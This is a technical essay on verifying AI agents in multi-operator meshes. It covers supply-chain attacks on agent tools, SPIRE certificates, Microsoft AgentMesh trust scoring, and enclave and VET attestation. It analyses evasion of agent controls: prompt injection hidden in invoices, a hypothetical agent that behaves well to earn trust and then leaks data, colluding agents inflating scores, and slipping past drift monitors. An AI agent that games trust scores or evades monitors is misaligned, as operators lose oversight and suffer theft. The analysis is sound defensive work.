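An RA can check every signature correctly and still approve something harmful. In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi Security, which discovered the problem, reported that the server worked properly for 15 versions and that developers recommended it to each other. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that secretly copied every email to the developer. The package had 1,643 downloads in total before the developer deleted it, according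 to The Hacker News (2025).

A certificate tied to an exact tool list would have stopped an agent with the new version until somebody approved the update. But an RA that approved routine updates automatically would have signed this one, and a certificate for a range of versions would probably have covered it. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name, so an RA that checked provenance by requiring a build record from Postmark itself would have rejected even the earlier, harmless versions.

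Attackers have since used the same approach with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents can load. They copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

The TanStack attack is harder to defend against, because the malicious code came from the real publisher's build system. TanStack makes widely used packages for web developers. On 11 May 2026, attackers planted code in a store of files that several TanStack builds shared. The next official build loaded the code, which stole the build's login token. The code then used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

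Every malicious version had a valid build record with the correct repository, builder and workflow. An RA that checked all three would have accepted it. Several reports said the records met SLSA Level 3, but the SLSA project says the build system reached only Level 2 and that Level 3's isolation would have prevented this attack. The project's account seems right, but an RA that required Level 3 would also have rejected TanStack's legitimate releases, because they came from the same build system.

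Level 3 would not have stopped an attack three weeks later, in which attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to the source. At least 32 packages went out with valid build records, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The records were valid because the build system had correctly built the source it received. Preventing such an attack also requires evidence about the source, such as proof that a second developer reviewed each change.

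In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a further case in September.

### Narrowing suspicion and speeding up recall

Provenance is still useful after an attack, because it shows investigators where to look. TanStack's build records led to the workflow that had produced the malicious packages. Both runs of that workflow failed, but packages appeared while they were in progress. SLSA says an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes.

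Good records also limit how many people have to act. On 29 October 2026, a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. It collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that could give an attacker access, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The warning could be limited to people who had installed or updated the Windows or macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 from Cursor's marketplace that day. Copies from Anthropic's channels were clean, according to an Anthropic employee quoted in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An RA that stored the hash of the official copy could have distinguished it from the tampered one.

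On a mesh, the RA could do this search for everyone. Suppose it has registered 5,000 agents and stored the hashes of all their components. When a publisher announces a bad version, the RA can find the 40 agents that contain it and suspend only those the same day. Without the records, it would have to write to the operators of all 5,000 agents and wait for their replies, or suspend every agent.

The RA needs to find the affected agents and learn what the malicious code did before anyone noticed it. Grafana Labs, one of the companies hit through TanStack, finished its internal investigation on 27 May, 16 days after the attack. It concluded that the damage was limited to its environment on GitHub, a code-hosting service, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

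Provenance is much less useful for identifying an agent's owner. Two hundred review agents with identical code and models may all belong to one hotel owner, or to two hundred customers who bought the same popular product. An RA could treat the match as a reason to check the operators' legal identities more closely, but not as proof of Sybil identities.

The search also works only if the records are still accurate. For the MCP server that ran with 15 different sets of packages, a list made at registration would soon have been useless. Corelight fixed the problem on five servers by installing each one once, from a list of exact hashes, and turning off updates. Zorz reports that Corelight started the servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

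However, frozen software misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions available that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known weaknesses every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. An RA that ties certificates to exact hashes would have to approve such updates just as quickly, or its members would have to choose between running vulnerable software and losing access to the mesh.

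## Admission inside one organisation: SPIRE and AgentMesh

Signed build records and tool lists let a registration authority decide which program to approve. When a program later requests a credential, the authority must still verify that it is the approved one. This is easier inside a single company, which controls the machines and decides who may start programs on them. SPIRE checks facts about a program before issuing a credential. AgentMesh admits agents on weaker evidence, then continues to score their behaviour.

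### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs. Its names look like web addresses, for example spiffe://acme.example/ns/finance/sa/payments. SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, issues certificates that contain these names. It predates the current interest in AI agents and works for any program. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already uses SPIFFE in production together with other identity standards.

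In SPIRE, an administrator does the RA's job by writing a registration entry, which pairs a SPIFFE name with the properties a program must have to receive it. For a payments agent, the entry might require that Kubernetes run the program under the service account "payments" and that the program start from a container image (a packaged file) with an approved hash.

The rest is automatic, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains:

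1. A small helper program starts on each machine and proves to SPIRE's server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends an identity document that Amazon issued to the machine, and the server checks this with Amazon. Elsewhere, the proof may be a key in a TPM or a token that works only once.
2. The server gives the helper its own certificate and the registration entries for programs that may run on that machine. The helper requests those programs' certificates in advance and stores them.
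3. The payments agent starts and asks the helper for a certificate over a local connection.
4. The helper asks the core of the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up that process's user, service account and container image.
5. It compares these facts with the entries and hands over the matching certificate. If no entry matches, the agent gets no certificate.

(SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no AI.)

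The payments agent never has to state its name or send a password. In most systems, a program needs a first secret to obtain its other credentials, and developers have to store that secret somewhere. The predictable development credential at WorkOS is an example of how badly this can fail. With SPIRE, the agent can start without a secret and then use its certificate for mutual TLS with other programs.

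The helper gets its facts from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system can supply false ones and collect any certificate meant for that machine. The intruder can't collect certificates meant for other machines, because the server never sent the helper the entries for them. Detecting a tampered operating system requires measurements from protected hardware.

According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, SPIRE uses short-lived keys and certificates so that an attacker can't reuse a stolen key after it expires. If certificates last an hour, a key stolen at a random moment works for 30 minutes on average. Short lifetimes also simplify revocation, since an administrator can delete the registration entry and wait for the last certificate to expire. They don't help much against an intruder who is still inside the running agent, because the helper will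 keep giving that agent new certificates.

Mutual TLS also identifies only the two ends of one connection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that if an agent's request passes through a gateway, the service behind the gateway receives the gateway's certificate. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) therefore combines SPIFFE with token exchange, so that each request also carries the identity of the user the agent is working for.

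### The false payment processor

A SPIFFE certificate identifies a program, but on an A2A network the program's agent card lists its abilities. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) gives the example of a malicious program that publishes a card in which it claims to be the "Payment Processor". Other agents searching for a payment service could find this card and send their orders to the malicious program.

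Red Hat's solution uses Kagenti, open-source software that manages AI agents on Kubernetes. The company's policy specifies which service account may serve the payment processor's card. When the real agent starts, a setup program gets a certificate from SPIRE, signs the card with the matching private key and attaches the certificate. Kagenti checks the signature and compares the SPIFFE name in the certificate with the expected one.

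Suppose the malicious program runs under the service account "demo". SPIRE will give it only demo's certificate, so a card it signs will contain the wrong name. If it copies the real card and changes the address, the signature will no longer match. An unaltered copy would send callers to the real payment processor.

After a failed check in audit mode, Kagenti records a warning but continues to trust the card. This is sensible while a company is fixing its own mistakes, but it means other agents can still find an impostor. In strict mode, Kagenti marks the card as untrusted and can cut the program off from other agents.

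Two ways of cheating remain. Anyone with permission to start programs under the "payments" account can obtain the payment processor's identity, so the company has to guard that permission as carefully as a CA guards its key. An attacker could also tamper with the company's build system and put an altered card into the genuine program. SPIRE would still issue the right certificate, and the program would sign the altered card. Red Hat's engineers say they are exploring a second signature, made when the card is built, to detect this tampering. The work is still in development and isn't part of a supported product.

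### Two agents with the same identity

Suppose the finance department runs two agents from the same container image under the same service account. One has instructions to check invoices for errors, and the other to approve any invoice under $10,000. Both load their instructions from a database after they start.

| What the helper looks up | Invoice checker | Invoice approver |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | invoices | invoices |
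| Hash of container image | Starts with 9c2f | Starts with 9c2f |
| Instructions | Not checked | Not checked |
| Name in the certificate | spiffe://acme.example/ns/finance/sa/invoices | spiffe://acme.example/ns/finance/sa/invoices |

If both agents run on the same machine, they even receive the same stored certificate. A payment service that accepts approvals from one must accept them from the other. An attacker could get the checker to approve an invoice by hiding instructions in it, and the payment service would receive a valid request from an authorised name.

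The same problem makes it hard to investigate mistakes. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from Solo.io, which sells networking software, describes a hypothetical case in which four copies of a trading agent share one SPIFFE name. One copy starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., within its permissions, because it has built up a different context from the others. The name in the logs doesn't show which copy did it. The post proposes adding a number to each copy's name. That would help auditors, but the payment service still couldn't match each number to its instructions. The post also acknowledges that access rules are hard to write for names the system generates as it runs.

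A better fix for the two invoice agents is to give each role its own service account and build its instructions into its container image. The two images would then have different hashes, and editing an agent's instructions would change its image's hash. The company would have to build and register a new image after every edit, which is reasonable for an agent that approves payments. This fix still wouldn't protect the checker from text hidden in an invoice.

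### AgentMesh: identifiers and human sponsors

AgentMesh is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that Microsoft (2026) announced in April and designed to work with existing agent frameworks. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May, describes how AgentMesh identifies and scores agents.

In AgentMesh, each agent's identifier is did:mesh: followed by a random string, usually 32 characters long. A registry links the identifier to the agent's public key, its permitted actions and the email address of a human sponsor. The agent replaces its key every 24 hours by default. It signs the new key with the old one, so peers can follow the change and the identifier stays the same. The invoice checker and the invoice approver would have separate identifiers and keys, even if they started from the same image.

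The sponsor is the person responsible for the agent, and any sub-agent the agent creates inherits the same sponsor. Microsoft promises that accountability "traces to a verified person", but its rules require only an email address with an @ sign. Microsoft recommends that a company verify the sponsor before the agent rises above the standard level of trust. The registry may choose to require attestation as well. A company with a staff directory can easily verify sponsors and should make verification a condition of registration.

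The agent also receives access tokens, which last 15 minutes by default and cover only some of its permitted actions. Unlike a certificate, a token works for anyone who copies it, so a short lifetime matters even more for tokens than for certificates.

### The handshake

Before two agents communicate, they go through a challenge and response, as in mutual TLS. The peer has 30 seconds to answer the caller's challenge. The caller takes the peer's public key from the registry and confirms that the peer is registered, active and allowed to do what the caller needs. The caller also checks the peer's trust score, a number from 0 to 1,000.

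A peer can include its own score in its reply, but callers must ignore that figure and use the registry's. In an example from Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion specification, a peer passes every identity check but is refused because its score is 500 and the default minimum is 700.

Every new agent starts with a score of 500, which is 200 points below the default minimum, so peers that use the default settings reject all newcomers. A new agent has to earn the missing points from work that doesn't involve those peers, or the operator has to lower the minimum. Callers may reuse the result of a successful handshake for 15 minutes. An agent that loses its registration could therefore still be trusted for up to 15 minutes, unless the caller demands a fresh check.

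### Computing a trust score

AgentMesh sorts scores into five levels: "untrusted" below 300, "probationary" from 300, "standard" from 500, "trusted" from 700 and "verified partner" from 900. By default, an agent that falls below 300 loses its credentials.

The score combines five measures of conduct, each from 0 to 100. Their weights are 0.25 for policy compliance, 0.25 for security, 0.20 for output quality, 0.15 for efficient use of resources and 0.15 for cooperation with other agents. Each event sends a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) to one or more measures:

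new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × 100 × signal

The total score is the weighted average multiplied by 10. The toolkit's Rust code, *agentmesh 3.7.0* on docs.rs, starts each measure at 50, which gives the required starting score of 500.

Suppose the invoice checker completes ten tasks. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the toolkit, each success sends a signal of 1 to policy compliance and output quality. The first success raises both scores from 50 to 55, and the tenth brings them to 100 − 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 82.6. The agent then tries to send data to an outside address, and this attempt sends a signal of 0 to security.

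| After this event | Policy compliance | Output quality | Security | Resources and cooperation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 each | 500 |
| Ten completed tasks | 82.6 | 82.6 | 50 | 50 each | 647 |
| Attempt to send data outside | 82.6 | 82.6 | 45 | 50 each | 634 |
| Two more completed tasks | 85.9 | 85.9 | 45 | 50 each | 649 |

Completing two routine tasks raises an agent's score by more than an attempt to leak data lowers it, because averaging lets good marks in one area cancel out bad marks in another. At the extreme, an agent that fails every security check but is perfect on the other four measures settles at a score of 750, which is enough to count as trusted. A separate minimum for security would prevent this.

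The Rust code also departs from the specification. It ignores the weights and averages only the measures that have received a signal. After ten completed tasks, the invoice checker would therefore have a score of 826 instead of 647.

### Decay, spreading distrust and sudden changes

By default, an agent's score falls by 2 points an hour when it receives no positive signals, to a minimum of 100. An agent with a score of 720 that is idle for 62 hours over a weekend loses 124 points and its "trusted" status. A new agent that nobody uses falls below 300 in just over four days. An agent that runs the monthly payroll would fall to 100 before each payday, so its operator would have to change the rate or restore the agent's credentials every month.

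Because scores decay over time, a good score reflects recent work. But an idle agent's score also falls, as if the agent had become more dangerous, when often it has just had nothing to do.

A bad event also costs the agent's partners some points. The agent itself loses 100 points multiplied by the event's severity, which runs from 0 to 1. Another agent that has dealt with it directly loses

severity × interaction weight × 0.3 × 100 × 0.5

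The interaction weight is the number of interactions between the agent and its partner divided by 100, capped at 1. For an event of severity 0.5, the agent loses 50 points and a close partner loses 7.5. The partner's own partners can lose half as much as the partner did, and the effect spreads no further.

This makes sense if close partners are likely to share a fault or an intruder. But an attacker could also exploit it by registering 14 agents, having each deal with the payments agent 100 times, and then having all of them commit the most serious violation. The payments agent would lose 14 × 15 = 210 points. If it started at 500, it would fall to 290 and lose its credentials without having done anything wrong.

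AgentMesh looks for sudden changes by comparing an agent's actions in the past hour with those of the past 30 days. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two mixtures of actions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here *p* is an action's share of the past hour and *q* is its usual share. A result above 0.5 raises an alert. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are normally payments and the rest are reading invoices. If payments rise to 40%, the result is 0.31. At 50% it is 0.51, which triggers the alert. The agent could therefore quadruple its usual share of payments without raising an alert. It could also send them all to a new recipient, because the calculation counts only the type of action.

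An entirely new type of action has the opposite effect, giving a result of about 0.95 even if it accounts for only one in 20 actions. This would raise an alert when a coding agent suddenly starts browsing the web, but also whenever an operator gives an agent a new tool. The operator has to decide what to do about each alert.

A simpler monitor in the toolkit automatically isolates an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 refused requests.

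### Revocation and starting again

An operator can suspend an agent, which is reversible, or revoke it, which is supposed to be permanent. However, the specification also includes a list of revocations that can expire or that an administrator can cancel, and it doesn't explain how these fit with permanent revocation. It also requires software to assume a score of 500 if it can't find an agent's record, so an agent with a score of 150 would return to the standard level if its record went missing. This default contradicts Microsoft's requirement that its software refuse access when a check fails.

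The sponsor of a revoked agent can also register a new one, with a new identifier and a clean record. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, which advises companies on how to use the scores, gives sponsors a reason to do this. An agent that returns after a quarantine gets a score of 300, while a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor gets 600. The registry can list every agent with the same sponsor, so a company could give a new agent the score of the sponsor's last one, though neither document requires this.

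### The patient attacker

An attacker could also behave well until its agent has earned enough trust to do damage. Under the specification's rules, an agent that starts with a trust score of 500 and does nothing but complete tasks reaches 700 after 21 of them. If it instead receives 16 perfect signals on each of the five measures, it reaches 907 and becomes a verified partner. The specification sets no minimum time, so an agent might manage this in an afternoon. Two agents with the same owner could get there faster by accepting each other's work, because the specification has no rule about who may send positive signals.

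The calibration guide is stricter, limiting gains to 50 points a day and requiring seven days of observation before an agent moves up a level. A new agent would then need at least a week to become a verified partner, or two if the wait applies to each promotion. That would stop an impatient attacker, but one planning to steal from a company can probably wait two weeks.

An agent can gain a lot by waiting. A sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial lets verified partners do anything and applies this rule before all others. But even the most serious violation deducts only 100 points when distrust spreads, so an agent at 907 would drop to 807 and still be trusted.

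The toolkit may not count the theft as a violation. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an agent that has permission to read a database and send Slack messages. The agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel. The toolkit allows both steps because it checks each action separately, and it could record them as successes and raise the agent's score.

Three defences in Microsoft's specification may not stop the attacker. An operator can cap the trust score of any sub-agent so that an attacker can't create sub-agents with more trust than their parent, but this doesn't affect agents that register directly. Score decay affects only agents that stop receiving positive signals, so it doesn't affect the attacker's agent, which keeps working. Comparing an agent's behaviour with its past 30 days can miss an attacker who changes behaviour gradually or uses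 familiar actions for a new purpose.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists trust decay, revocation and an emergency stop as protection against rogue agents. The main remaining risks it lists include lax policies and rushed human approvals, but not an agent that earns trust in order to abuse it. It does recommend explicit approval for destructive or financial actions, which is the best defence against such an agent, provided that a high trust score never removes the need for approval. Microsoft is also developing policies that would assess whole sequences of actions, which could detect the theft of the customer list.

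### Are the weights sound?

Neither the specification nor the calibration guide cites any data for its weights, and the two disagree on most of the important numbers.

| Rule | Specification | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the score | Five | Four |
| Weight of policy compliance | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Starting score | 500 | 600 with a verified sponsor, 450 with no sponsor |
| Loss after two idle weeks | Up to 672 points | About 14 points |
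| Limit on gains | None | 50 points a day |

The levels also differ between sources. "Standard" starts at a score of 500 in the specification but at 400 in the tutorial. Under the specification, an agent with a score of 250 would lose its credentials, but the Rust code revokes credentials only when the score falls below 200.

Some of these numbers may be reasonable guesses, and operators can change many of them. But a score of 700 has no fixed meaning if it depends on which document or programming language the operator used. To justify the weights, Microsoft would have to show that agents with low scores later caused more harm than agents with high ones, and that different weights predicted the harm less well. Until then, a company can use a falling score as a reason to investigate an agent, but a high score is a poor reason to grant an agent more power.

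### What each system stops

| | SPIRE | AgentMesh |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Gets no certificate | Fails the handshake |
| Impostor | Needs the right service account or control of the machine | Needs the other agent's key, but can name a false sponsor |
| Sybil identities | Need an administrator's approval, though copies can share a name | Each starts with a score of 500 |
| Altered agent | Gets no certificate if its image hash changed, but new instructions go unnoticed | Goes unnoticed unless its conduct changes |
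| Rogue member | Keeps receiving certificates | May lose points, and can lose its credentials |

SPIRE's results are easier to check because a service account either matches the registration entry or doesn't, so two administrators who look at the same program will agree. AgentMesh has to turn judgements about quality and cooperation into numbers, but it can respond to conduct that SPIRE never examines.

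A company can use both SPIRE and AgentMesh, because AgentMesh agents can carry SPIFFE certificates. It could require a certificate from SPIRE before an agent may register, and then track the invoice checker and the invoice approver separately by their AgentMesh identifiers. The company would still have to write rules about what each agent may do. If nobody loads any rules, the toolkit allows every action, even though its dashboard may show the agents as "governed". Microsoft's software creates identifiers that start with either did:mesh or did:agentmesh, depending on the programming language, so a rule written for one prefix won't apply to agents with the other.

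## Proving what an agent is running: enclaves and execution traces

SPIRE gets its facts about a program from the operating system, so whoever controls the machine can supply false ones. Inside one company, that is usually a trusted administrator, but on a mesh with many operators, it is often the operator whose honesty a peer wants to check. The route vendor, for example, owns the server its agent runs on and could configure it to report anything about the agent.

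A peer has two ways to avoid relying on the host, the party that controls the machine. The agent can run in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), which is an area of memory that the host cannot read. Or the host can supply proof of each step the agent took, as in a scheme called VET.

### Measuring software as it loads

Intel's SGX protects part of a program in an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory and can produce evidence of the software inside. This goes further than the Agent Identity Registry, which ties an agent to a chip.

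As the software loads, the processor, or software that it has already measured, hashes each component and adds the result to a running measurement:

M_new = H(M_old || H(component))

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. Suppose the route vendor's enclave loads three components. With invented hashes, the measurement would develop like this:

| Component loaded | Measurement now starts with |
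|---|---|
| None | 0000 |
| Firmware | 3fa2 |
| Operating system | c81d |
| Route program | 52e9 |

Each measurement depends on everything loaded before it, so if the vendor tampers with the operating system, the second measurement and the final one both change. Software that loads later can add to the measurement but can't reset it, and finding an extra component that restores the approved value is infeasible. The peer can therefore check the whole stack by comparing the final measurement with an approved value, which may come from a signed build.

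### What the nonce and the key prevent

When the planner's agent wants evidence from the vendor's agent, they go through these steps:

1. The planner's agent sends a fresh nonce.
2. The vendor's enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
4. The planner's agent checks that the signature leads back to the processor's maker, that the nonce is its own and that the measurement is an approved one.
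5. It uses the public key from the report to set up the connection, which only the holder of the private key can complete.

As in mutual TLS, the nonce prevents reuse, so the vendor can't replace its software and keep presenting an old report.

The vendor could also cheat by running the approved program in a real enclave just to obtain reports, while another program deals with customers. The other program would forward each nonce to the enclave and return a valid report. Including the enclave's public key in the report prevents this, because the other program would also need the matching private key, which it can't get.

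Even this doesn't establish which machine is at the other end. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation to a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). None stopped relay attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. A mesh should also require the agent's ordinary certificate, so that the malicious machine would need to steal a second key.

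### Instructions outside the measured image

An enclave wouldn't reveal the vendor's new instruction to favour a partner's toll roads if the program fetched that instruction from a database after the last measurement.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the database | Give the fastest route | Prefer our partner's toll roads |
| Measurement of firmware, system and program | 52e9 | 52e9 |
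| Measurement if the instructions count as a fourth component | a07b | 1c64 |

On Tuesday the planner's agent receives a report with a fresh nonce, the right key and an approved measurement, and accepts it. To expose the vendor's change to the instructions, the program has to add them to the measurement every time it fetches them, before it passes them to the model. If it measures them only at startup, the vendor can change them afterwards without being detected.

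If a vendor keeps its agent's instructions or code secret, a peer has only a hash to judge them by. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a workaround in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the private code and issues an audit tied to the code's hash. Peers can then check the agent's hash against the audit without reading the code, but they have to trust that the model assessed the code correctly.

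### A guardrail in an enclave

Some systems deliberately leave the agent out of the measurement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose enclave contains a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and responses. The processor measures the guardrail and the software around it before the developer's private agent loads. Users receive evidence that a response went through the guardrail, but the agent and its instructions stay secret.

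Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check caught every change. Running inside the enclave made guardrail checks and responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing the evidence added a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds.

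The enclave also needed a machine with more memory, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The increase would matter much more to a hobbyist than to a payments company.

The evidence shows that the guardrail ran, not that it worked. One of the two guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test. Both are open source, so a malicious developer can study them and design an agent to get past them. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail entirely. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and warn against advertising the scheme as proof of safety.

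### Measuring the model too

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that covers much more of the agent. Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP and runs their model on an NVIDIA H100 processor with similar protection. Its evidence covers the agent's code, the model's weights, any add-on weights, the policy that limits the agent's actions, and each request and result.

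Omega takes 8.3 seconds to measure the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for a request and its result. A peer that wanted everything measured again before each message would wait nearly 26 seconds. Omega can store the measurements of parts that haven't changed, so later requests take little more than 0.2 seconds to measure.

In tests on web tasks, each agent turn took 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, which are lighter. These figures exclude measurement time. The prototype also lacked two features of the design, measured startup and the hardware barrier between agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

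### When somebody can touch the machine

Omega's design does not cover physical attacks, and several recent findings show that this omission matters. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted data from protected servers using a module that cost less than 50 euros and required only limited access to the server's circuit board.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, even if it runs outside an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without any protection.

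Another attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a rogue virtual machine on Intel TDX present the measurement of an approved one. Some of their other results, such as reading a victim's memory, work only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The forged measurement also works in the stricter mode, so switching to that mode doesn't help a peer that relies on attestation.

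AMD and Intel consider physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out any mitigation for TEE.fail, and in *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps its earlier position. After the previous attacks, Intel (2025) advised anyone who relies on a platform to understand how well its owner protects it physically. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that trusted execution environments are supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers.

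In a mesh, the risk of a physical attack on an enclave depends on who has the machine. If the vendor rents a server in a guarded data centre, it can't touch the hardware, so an attack would need an insider. If the server is in the vendor's own office, the enclave has to withstand the vendor, who has the best access to it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that preventing the 2025 attacks requires a change to the processor's memory encryption, so current machines will stay vulnerable.

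A mesh could therefore require proof of where an enclave is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who builds such systems, compares the large cloud providers. Evidence from Amazon and Microsoft shows that the machine is in their cloud. Google's standard evidence for TDX and SEV-SNP machines doesn't, so a private server with the same firmware could produce a matching report. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. Requiring proof of location would exclude agents that run on their operators' own machines and make every member depend on the cloud companies.

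Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious host forge valid attestation reports on SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor.

### VET: an identity document for each part

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main attacker. The host may swap the model, change the agent's inputs or make up its answers. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain.

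VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) divides an agent into a model and a set of tools. The execution trace lists what the model wrote at each step, which tools it called and what they returned. An Agent Identity Document pairs each part with a way to verify it. A sample document for a trading agent has two entries:

| Part | Description | How a peer verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o at OpenAI's address, with hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies | A notarised web session, with the notary's public key |
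| Price feed | CoinGecko's price service, with hashes of the corresponding code | Agreement within a committee of seven |

Unlike an agent card, this document lets a peer check each answer against the description. The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so the agent gets a new ID if the operator declares a different model. If the operator switches models without declaring the change, the agent's proofs no longer match its ID.

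The composition theorem shows that if the method for each part always accepts honest proofs and almost never accepts forged ones, the same is true of the combined check. The peer also confirms that the steps fit together, for example that the price the tool returned is the price the model received. A false trace whose steps fit together must contain at least one forged proof, which the method for that part almost never accepts. If a trace has 100 proofs and an attacker has a one-in-a-trillion chance of forging each, the chance of any forgery is at most one in ten billion.

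The theorem covers only attackers that every method can withstand. If the price feed relied on an enclave and somebody tampered with the enclave's machine, the trading agent could act on a false price even though the proof for its model would still be valid.

### Notarised web sessions

Most agents call a model on another company's servers. A recording of the host's encrypted (TLS) session with that company would not prove to a peer that the reply came from the model. Both ends of a TLS session share the keys that protect the messages, so the host could have written the reply itself.

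VET brings in a notary, which holds part of the session's keys:

1. The host and the notary jointly open a connection to the model's server. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends the prompt and receives the reply. The notary takes part in the encryption but never sees the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session, a value that fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the peer the parts it wants to disclose and hides others, such as its password for the model.
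5. The peer checks the notary's signature, the server's identity and whether the request and reply fit the code in the identity document.

The model company doesn't have to change anything. The host can also hide its instructions in step 4, but then the peer can't judge them.

The peer must trust the notary not to collude with the host. A dishonest operator could name a notary it runs, and every proof would still match the identity document. The mesh should therefore choose the notaries itself or divide the job among several independent ones.

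An enclave can do a similar job to a proxy that relays requests and signs what passes through. The enclave is faster, but anyone who breaks into it can read the prompts and passwords.

### The cost of notarisation

Grigor and colleagues measured how long five models took to answer a short message, and how long the 32nd message of a notarised conversation took:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
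|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and longer text takes longer to notarise. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it was more than threefold for four of the five models. They suggest summarising older messages to keep requests short.

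They also built VeriTrade, a working trading agent. It fetches prices through an enclave proxy, because prices are public, and notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 through a proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades a few times a day. On a busy mesh, members would probably want to notarise only important steps, such as payments.

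### Old answers and convenient answers

VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent. The host could save an agent's advice to buy, along with its valid proof, and present it a week later as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random values.

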